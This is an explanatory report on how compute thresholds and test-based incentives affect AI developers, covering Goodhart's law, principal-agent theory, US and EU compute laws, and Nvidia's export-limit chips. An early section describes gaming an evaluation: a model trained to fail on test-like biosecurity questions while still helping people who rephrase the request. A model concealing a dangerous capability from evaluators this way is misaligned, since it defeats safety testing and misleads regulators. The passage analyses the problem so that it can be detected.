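# How compute-linked and evaluation-linked incentives change what AI developers do

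## What developers are rewarded for, and what a reform changes

Compute-linked and evaluation-linked incentives are duties, costs and rewards that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face based on things an outsider can measure. The first kind depends on computing power, and the second on the results of tests, audits and ratings. Governments use both to steer companies whose internal decisions they mostly cannot observe. Customers and investors also create incentives when they buy or fund the top-ranked model, usually without meaning to steer anyone.

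Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They earn revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that build products on their models. They also need investment, because they have to pay for chips and data centres well before they have a model to sell. Being first with a new ability helps them attract both revenue and investment, since customers who have built their work around one model are slow to switch. Ranking high on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, also helps because buyers have few other quick ways to tell two models apart. Researchers who can train these models are scarce. Many want to work where the strongest models are, and some will only work where they think managers take safety seriously.

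Developers are rewarded for safety indirectly. A developer may lose customers if its model causes a public disaster, or lose researchers if it has a reputation for recklessness, but most safety work produces nothing that a buyer can see. An *incentive reform* tries to alter this. The term means a change in what a developer gains or loses that is meant to alter its conduct.

### From purpose to response

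A *compute-linked incentive* is a duty, cost or reward that depends on the amount, price or availability of computing power. For example, the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers once a model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP) passes a set amount. The EU also gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers through its AI Factories programme.

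An *evaluation-linked incentive* depends on the result of a test, audit or rating. Several frontier developers have accepted a burden of this kind in their safety frameworks, which are published rules that set out the safeguards each dangerous capability requires. If a test shows that a model has such a capability, the company has promised to add the safeguards before release. The most obvious evaluation-linked reward is a high place on a public leaderboard, which brings customers and press coverage. That reward is an incentive but not a reform, because nobody designed it to make developers safer.

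An incentive linked to compute or evaluations has four parts: a purpose, a proxy, a consequence that someone attaches to the proxy, and the developer's response. Suppose a government's purpose is to keep the public from getting hold of a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Measuring this directly would require letting an amateur try, so an evaluator asks the model a set of questions about laboratory work and records the score. The score is the *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the purpose. The consequence is a rule that a developer must add safeguards before release if its model scores above a certain level, called a capability threshold. The response is whatever the developer then does.

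An incentive based on a model evaluation can fail at any step. If the test questions don't measure what an amateur could really do with the model, even a developer that complies in good faith will achieve little. If nobody has committed to act on the score, the test provides information but doesn't change anyone's incentives. Even with good questions and a real consequence, the outcome depends on how the developer chooses to get the score it wants.

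### Real response, gaming and avoidance

A developer facing this rule could remove the relevant scientific papers from its training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. The model would then score lower because it is less capable in that area. This is a *real response*, a change in conduct that serves the purpose of the reform.

The developer could instead train the model to fail on questions that resemble those in the test, while an amateur who phrases the request differently still gets a useful answer. The score falls by just as much. This is *gaming*, a change that improves the measured result without serving the purpose of the measurement.

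A developer could also keep the model for internal use, or offer it only in countries without the rule, so that no test takes place. This is *avoidance*, in which the developer moves outside the rule's scope. If a duty starts at a certain amount of training compute, the developer can avoid it by stopping training just below that amount.

That last case shows why a classification needs to consider the rule's purpose as well as the developer's conduct. A shorter training run that yields a less dangerous model serves part of that purpose, even though the developer owes no duties under the rule. But if the developer restores the lost ability by other means, such as letting the model compute for longer on each answer, the rule has only reduced training compute.

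Outsiders judging a reform may be unable to tell a real response from gaming, because both can produce the same number. Avoidance produces either no number or one well below the threshold. Falling scores are therefore weak evidence that models have become safer unless someone also has a measurement that the developer did not prepare for.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) formally models these distinctions in a neighbouring field, where several organisations train a shared model on a platform without pooling their data. The paper separates true welfare, meaning how well the shared model serves the people it is for, from the metrics that the platform can observe. Participants' rewards depend on the metrics, and participants can stay out of any round. The paper measures how easily participants can game a set of rules with a manipulability index,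 defined as the largest gain in the metric that a participant can get per unit of welfare lost.

Kim and colleagues also model a platform that penalizes gaming. Weak penalties leave harmful gaming profitable, while very strong ones also discourage harmless cooperation, and near certain tipping points a small increase can set off a wave of exits. So in this model, penalties meant to stop gaming can cause avoidance. They support these results with simulations and a small image-classification experiment, but have no data on frontier developers, who have far more at stake in staying or leaving than a client in a simulation.

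### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a proxy will become unreliable once consequences are attached to it long predates AI policy. The best-known statement of it comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that an oil shock and a property crash could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

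At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that any statistical regularity people find "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a humorous aside and said he had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's wording is neater, but it omits a point that *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes. The regularity is real, not spurious, but it holds only under the institutions in place when the data were collected, and targeting it changes those institutions. A benchmark can work the same way. Its scores may track general ability well while developers have no particular reason to train for it, but even a strong past correlation gives little guide to what will happen once they do.

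People who cite Goodhart usually leave out his point in *Goodhart's law* that the authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour to do so, or ignore it when they notice that the firms they regulate are manipulating the result. A government that has announced a testing regime for AI would have the same reason to accept good scores without much scrutiny.

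Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a law similar to Goodhart's in the 1970s. He held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part goes beyond Goodhart's law because it says that a target can corrupt the activity being measured as well as the indicator.

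One of Campbell's examples shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. An easy way to raise it was to record complaints only after they were solved, which made the statistic unreliable. The pressure also distorted justice, because police and prosecutors gave lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to more unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell relied on believed that some of those confessions were false.

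Campbell's closest parallel to AI testing is a schools experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items. When an outside evaluator found out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher test score and that they had delivered it. Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, so his complaint was about what happens to a test once pay depends on it.

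Neither law specifies how strong a reward has to be before it does harm, or whether a weak one might do some good. Goodhart wrote only that a regularity will "tend" to collapse, and Campbell that an indicator becomes "more" subject to corruption. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that a metric can help to improve a system, but that if people push on it far enough, further effort becomes useless or harmful. They distinguish several ways this happens. Economists have worked out one of them, the diversion of effort, in enough detail to say where the turning point lies.

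### Rewarding one task among several

The standard tool is the principal-agent model. A principal (such as an employer or a regulator) wants something done, and an agent (such as a worker or a developer) does it and decides how hard to try. Older versions of the model gave the agent one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the agent several, which changed much of the usual advice about rewards.

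Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. The opponents said a fixed salary would be better, and the model shows the conditions under which they are right.

Call the effort on basic skills *t*₁ and the effort on higher-order thinking *t*₂. Together they cost the teacher *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and are worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the school. The school sees only a noisy measure of *t*₁, with variance σ², and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher adds effort on basic skills until one more unit costs as much as the bonus. If the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus for the school is

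α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ² (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the school of one more unit of each kind of effort. *C*₂₂ is how quickly higher-order teaching gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as she does more work on basic skills. Their ratio, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, is the amount of higher-order teaching she gives up for each extra unit of work on basic skills. The numerator is the value of the effort the bonus adds minus the value of the effort it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk (*r*).

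When *C*₁₂ is positive, the two kinds of work compete for the teacher's time, and the best bonus is smaller than it would be if basic skills were her only task, and can be negative. When *C*₁₂ is negative, doing one kind of work makes the other easier, and the school should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then take the extreme case of a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor finds every hour of work equally demanding, however he spends it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for punctuality is then zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because any positive bonus leads him to spend every hour on finishing quickly. With a flat fee, he will still work willingly up to a point,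 and he will divide his hours as the owner wishes because he has no reason to prefer another division.

The result depends on that last assumption, that people do a certain amount of good work without a specific reward for it. This seems reasonable for a school. It is also plausible for the safety staff of an AI company, but nobody has measured how much unrewarded work they would do, or how much of it they would still do under a deadline.

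George Baker made a related point in 1992. In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the employer rewards an imperfect measure of the worker's contribution, so the worker puts effort into what raises the measure rather than where it is worth most. The employer then does best to offer a weaker incentive than the one-task theory recommends. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by their risk, which is the noise in the measure, and their distortion, which is the gap between what raises the measure and what raises the thing the employer cares about.

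The two need different remedies. Suppose a developer pays its testers for each way they find of tricking a model into breaking its rules. Even if the count is accurate, with hardly any noise, the testers will look for the many easy tricks and ignore the rare dangerous one. Counting again or more carefully won't change that.

### A hundred units of effort

An example with invented numbers shows how the diversion of effort works. An AI developer has 100 units of safety effort to divide between measured work, such as preparing for and passing a required set of tests, and unmeasured work, such as looking for dangers that no test covers yet. Let total safety be 2√(*m* × *u*), where *m* is measured work and *u* is unmeasured work. Under this formula, total safety is zero if the developer entirely neglects either kind of work.

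Without a government reward, the developer spends 20 units on measured work and 80 on unmeasured work, because its researchers prefer open-ended problems. Once a government starts rewarding measured work, the developer moves ten more units to it for each step up in the reward.

| Strength of reward | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
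| 6 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 7 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to a strength of 3, the reward improves safety by correcting a real neglect of testing. Each further increase makes the developer less safe, and at a strength of 6 it is exactly as safe as it was with no reform. A government that looks only at measured work would see it rise from 20 to 50, 80, 90 and 100, and could reasonably think its policy was succeeding. Nobody has cheated. Every unit of measured work is honest and would be worth having if it displaced nothing else.

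A stronger reward raises total safety only if the extra measured work adds more safety than the unmeasured work it displaces would have. At the 20/80 split, one more unit of measured work adds about 2 points of safety and the loss of one unit of unmeasured work removes about 0.5, so total safety rises. At 80/20, the gain is about 0.5 points and the loss is about 2, so total safety falls. This is the top line of the formula above, in the case where each added unit of measured work displaces exactly one unit of unmeasured work.

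An increase in measured work need not reduce unmeasured work by the same amount. Suppose the developer starts with 80 units of measured work and 20 of unmeasured work, and responds to a stronger reward by moving ten people from product work to measured safety work. If its other safety researchers stay where they are, it now has 90 units of measured work and 20 of unmeasured work, and safety rises from 80 to about 85. At the 80/20 starting point, the reward improves safety as long as each new unit of measured work displaces less than a quarter of a unit of unmeasured work. Safety rises further if the two kinds of work support each other. For example, if the software that the developer builds for the required tests also makes open-ended research easier, unmeasured work might grow from 20 to 25, and safety would reach about 95.

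So the answer depends on where the developer started, where the new effort came from, and how much of what matters the test doesn't measure. Two governments could therefore pass the same reform and get opposite results, and outsiders seldom have the facts to predict which result to expect.

### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence for the multitask model comes from other industries. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reported that empirical studies had found agents shifting their activity towards whatever their pay rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which sell through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents on commission in others. The best predictor of the choice was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales, and firms tended to use employees where measurement was difficult. The theory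 expects employees to work for weaker commissions, so this pattern fits it, but the research observed what firms chose and did not test what happens when someone changes the reward.

The contractor's flat fee does not justify leaving AI developers alone, because the homeowner in that model controls everything the contractor earns and no government has that control over a developer. The market already pays generously for capability and speed. If a government withdraws its reward for measured safety work, developers may well put the freed effort into their next product rather than into unmeasured safety work.

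Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other instruments that suit this situation better. A principal can encourage a task it cannot measure by weakening the rewards for competing tasks or by restricting those tasks. They find that restrictions should be tightest where the valuable work is hardest to measure, so a firm has more reason to limit the private business of an office worker on a fixed wage than that of a salesperson on commission. A rule that delays every release for a fixed period, regardless of test scores, would work this way because it reduces what a developer gains by hurrying its researchers on to the next launch.

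The other instrument in their model is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong rewards and the hard-to-measure tasks to another with weak ones. For AI, that might mean strong rewards for developers that pass well-defined tests, and steady funding with no targets for a separate group that looks for the dangers those tests miss. The difficulty is that this group would need access to the developer's newest models, and the developer decides who gets it.

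## Legal duties triggered by training compute

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer owes legal duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each put one into law. They chose compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and that compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. They recommend that regulators use a threshold only to identify which models to look at, then test those models to help decide which safeguards they need.

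### Four laws and two thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026). Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way, whatever its training compute, after weighing criteria such as the model's size and the quality of its data (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

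The three American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and add a test based on revenue. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to anyone who trains or starts to train a model with that much compute. Every such "frontier developer" must publish basic facts about each new model on release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

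An early version of New York's RAISE Act, described in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered models above 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if that compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators then aligned the scope with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amending bill's definition, published by the New York State Senate, has the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million tier but no distillation clause. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

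Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Under the engrossed bill, the version one chamber sent to the other (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. They must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028.

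| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue line for heavier duties | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | In effect from January 2027, many duties from 2028 |

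The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the same model is below the threshold in all three states.

### Who counts, and what they count

Developers calculate their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods. In the first, the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in a little over three weeks and the American threshold in about eight months.

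The second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this formula, training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes just under 10²⁵ operations.

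Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model produced), even for samples the developer discarded. Developers need not count failed experiments, safety testing, or the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. They also need not count the compute used to train a larger model that they distil into a smaller one, or to train a reward model, which grades another model's answers during training.

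The American statutes have a much shorter rule for counting training compute. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definitions don't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and they set no method for estimating compute.

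EU developers may estimate training compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, as long as they document their assumptions. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows this margin partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training ends.

The laws also differ in how their thresholds can change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer could know before training that its model will be covered.

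### The threshold as a step in costs

The cost of complying with legal duties jumps at a compute threshold, while the value of the model rises smoothly with compute. An example with invented figures shows which developers have a reason to stay below the threshold.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute is worth *V* to a developer after it has paid for the compute, and that crossing the threshold brings compliance costs of *K*. The developer has planned a run *x* times the size of the threshold, which is as large as its supply of chips allows. If it shrinks the run to fit under the line, it saves *K* and loses *V* × log₁₀(*x*). So it gains by shrinking the run if

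*x* < 10^(*K*/*V*).

If compliance costs $20 million and a tenfold increase in training compute is worth $100 million, the limit is 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Developers shrink planned runs between 1.0 and 1.58 times the threshold to fit under it, and go ahead with larger ones. If a tenfold increase is worth $1 billion, the limit is 10^0.02, and developers shrink only runs that would exceed the threshold by less than about 5 percent.

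These ranges assume that a chip shortage limits the size of the run. A developer that could buy unlimited compute at a fixed price would enlarge the run until the last unit of compute added only as much value as it cost, so a slightly smaller run would be worth almost as much to it. In that case, using the same figures for value but measuring them before subtracting the cost of compute, the limits rise to about 3.1 and 1.4 times the threshold.

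Either way, a frontier developer has little reason to hold back for long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A developer growing at that pace would pass through the 5 percent range in under two weeks. A smaller developer has a wider range because a tenfold increase is worth less to it, so it would need three to four months, or longer if it grew more slowly. Thresholds are therefore most likely to distort the plans of companies just behind the frontier.

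The $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws softens this, because a smaller developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations has only the lighter duties. Article 51 has no revenue threshold. Compliance costs may also fall after a company's first covered model, because the company can reuse much of its safety framework for the second.

### Possible responses and drafting remedies

The most direct way for a developer to respond is to use less training compute. If many developers did this, it would cause *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Lawmakers can reduce bunching by phasing in duties at several levels of compute, so that each step is small. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold also helps, because a developer can't be sure that a slightly smaller training run will free it from the duties.

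A developer could also shift effort towards kinds of compute that the law doesn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several techniques that make a model more capable with little extra training compute, including reusing existing models and using more compute when a model answers questions. They estimate that reuse can save up to about ten times the training compute, and they want regulators to adjust compute totals for such savings. They acknowledge that their estimates rest on experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Erben and colleagues prefer a broad rule that counts all compute that directly updates a released model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They also warn that each new definition will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

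Some disputes will be about what counts as a single model. If a company heavily modifies another company's model, the law has to specify which of them owes the duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider once its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The American laws count a developer's later modifications towards the total, so a developer can't restart the count by calling an update a new model.

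Non-disclosure is harder to prevent through the wording of the law. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report compute estimates from both methods, so that regulators can check them for inconsistencies. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, protect whistleblowers, and get usage records from cloud companies. Getting those records would probably require new legal powers, and cloud companies might resist, citing client confidentiality.

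Finally, a developer can withdraw from a market. Under the EU guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer whose model ends up in someone else's product in the EU keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution there. Leaving California, New York or Illinois is less attractive because the developer would lose its customers there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three states' laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based.

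### Whether compute is hard to game

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is relatively hard to game because, for a given model design and training method, using less of it generally makes a model less capable and so less dangerous. They accept that methods improve, but regard this as gradual progress rather than circumvention.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed the link between compute and risk in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, warns that thresholds could reward developers for gaming the compute count instead of addressing risks. Better data, better designs and later fine-tuning can all improve a model without a matching rise in compute. The paper cites Llama-3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Cohere has an interest in the matter because it sells models and would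 have to comply with such rules, but the example holds up. By the 6 × *P* × *D* formula and the developers' published token counts, the Llama model took about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

The models in that comparison were released seven months apart, so it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. It doesn't show that a developer could get the same ability with a fifth of the compute at any one time. Heim and Koessler's claim still holds, but in a narrower form.

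The growth of reasoning training is a more serious problem for these thresholds. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute of the original training, and they think that spending the same compute on more of the original training would have made almost no difference.

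Both the EU and the American rules count the compute used for reasoning training, but they count every operation equally, however much ability it adds. The EU total leaves out some of the compute that makes reasoning training work, such as the compute used to train reward models. In 2024, when fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's figures for o1 undermine that advice, although they are informed guesses because OpenAI has not published its compute.

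Heim later co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which accepts that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. The study still calls training compute the best measure available before release, and the Epoch article defends it as a way to identify which models deserve scrutiny. The two sides now disagree less about the facts than about how much a law should rely on training compute. A poor proxy is acceptable for a threshold that only triggers closer scrutiny, but not for one that determines which developers must have safeguards at all, because a capable model just below the line would escape both the scrutiny and the safeguards.

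### What is known about AI developers

Nobody has shown that an AI developer shrank a training run to stay below a legal threshold, and the data needed to detect this are poor.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 known models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none with more than 10²⁶. By mid-2026 a handful had passed 10²⁶, and Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 will have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, the thresholds will increasingly apply to companies well behind the frontier, which have more reason than the leaders to reduce their training compute to stay below them.

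Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule of this kind would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But as the threshold rose, the rule would gradually stop covering models whose dangerous abilities hadn't changed.

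All these counts depend heavily on outside estimates, because leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the figure for GPT-4 in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Erben and colleagues note that among the makers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or compute. This secrecy is hard to blame on thresholds alone, because OpenAI already had a commercial motive when it withheld GPT-4's figure, seven months before President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold.

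GPT-5 is the case that looks most like gaming compute thresholds. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and Epoch estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the newer, better model had taken less compute to train. Epoch also offered a commercial explanation. Reasoning training improved models more per unit of compute, and OpenAI could apply it to a smaller model sooner than it could scale it up to a very large one.

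The legal timetable is also evidence against gaming. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until late September, so no American duty at 10²⁶ was in force when GPT-5 came out. Most outside estimates put both models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. OpenAI could have anticipated SB 53, which was already before the legislature, so the dates don't rule out gaming. But compute would also fall from one model to the next at any developer that found a more efficient training method.

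Better evidence would be a cluster of runs just under a threshold, at several companies, that appeared only after a law took effect. Outsiders can't look for this at present because their estimates of training compute are often uncertain by a factor of two or more. In the illustrative example with scarce chips, the largest cut worth making is about 37 percent of the planned run for the smaller developer and about 5 percent for the frontier developer. A 5 percent cut couldn't be detected even from the EU's confidential filings, which have a 30 percent tolerance.

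### Chips designed to fit export limits

Companies' responses to legal thresholds are easier to see with chips, because manufacturers publish exact specifications. Since 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the dominant maker of such chips, has repeatedly designed new ones to fit the limits. These export limits are the closest natural experiment to a compute threshold for AI developers.

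In late August 2022 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. On 7 October the Commerce Department published general rules that required a licence for any chip that passed both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which mattered because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

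The A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, with the same score and a link speed of 400. In March 2023 it confirmed a similar version of the H100, the H800. Neither redesign reduced the chip's processing score, because slower links were enough to avoid the rule.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
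|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

Chinese developers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained a highly capable model on 2,048 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another. The standard formula, applied to the parameters active for each token, puts the run at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

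On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. A second test divided the score by the chip's area, to stop manufacturers from splitting the same computing power across smaller chips. Chips scoring at least 2,400 could also fall into a middle tier, for which exporters had to notify the government.

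Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368, which was 1.3 percent below 2,400. It also passed the area test. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that it could still do AI work, she would control it the next day, but Nvidia sold the H20 in China for over a year. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly in inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to grant licences, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

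The A800 and H800 were close to purely gaming the rules, since Nvidia changed one specification and left most of the chips' usefulness for training intact. The H20 was a real response to a rule meant to slow the training of large models, since Nvidia gave up about 85 percent of the H100's processing score. But Nvidia also raised the memory speed, which the 2023 rules did not limit and which matters most when a trained model answers users' questions. Reasoning models made that work far more important.

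Regulators took a year to close the first gap and another 18 months to close the second, while Nvidia had a new design ready within weeks or months. An AI developer would probably react less strongly to a compute threshold. Nvidia risked losing the whole sale if a chip exceeded the export limits, whereas a model trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations is still legal, and its developer faces paperwork, testing and some scrutiny. Nvidia could also calculate its chip's score exactly, and it knew from the published rules that a score of 2,399 would not trigger the 2,400 test.

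### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured bunching more precisely at a threshold in French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on several duties at once, including a works council and a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

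In tax filings, where French firms state their own headcount, an unusual number reported 49 employees. Researchers assumed that many of these firms were really staying small, which would be an economic loss to the country. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) checked this against payroll records in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?* The pile-up at 49 was much weaker in those records, and they concluded that many of the firms had under-reported their staff. A cluster of AI models just under 10²⁶ operations would likewise raise the question of whether developers were limiting their training compute or under-reporting it, and only a second, independent record of compute could answer it.

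### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that legal duties should depend on a company's yearly spending on AI research or on compute, rather than a model's training compute. Once that spending passed a set amount, the duties would cover the company's activities as a whole. A developer couldn't escape them by changing how it trained one model, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an update was a new model or which kinds of compute to count.

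They also argue that much of the danger comes from outside any single model. What an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the compute the system uses while running. A company also has to protect its research secrets and watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems, and neither task is tied to a particular model. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for product-by-product rules. Only about five to ten American firms work at the AI frontier, so a company-based rule could cover them without affecting many others.

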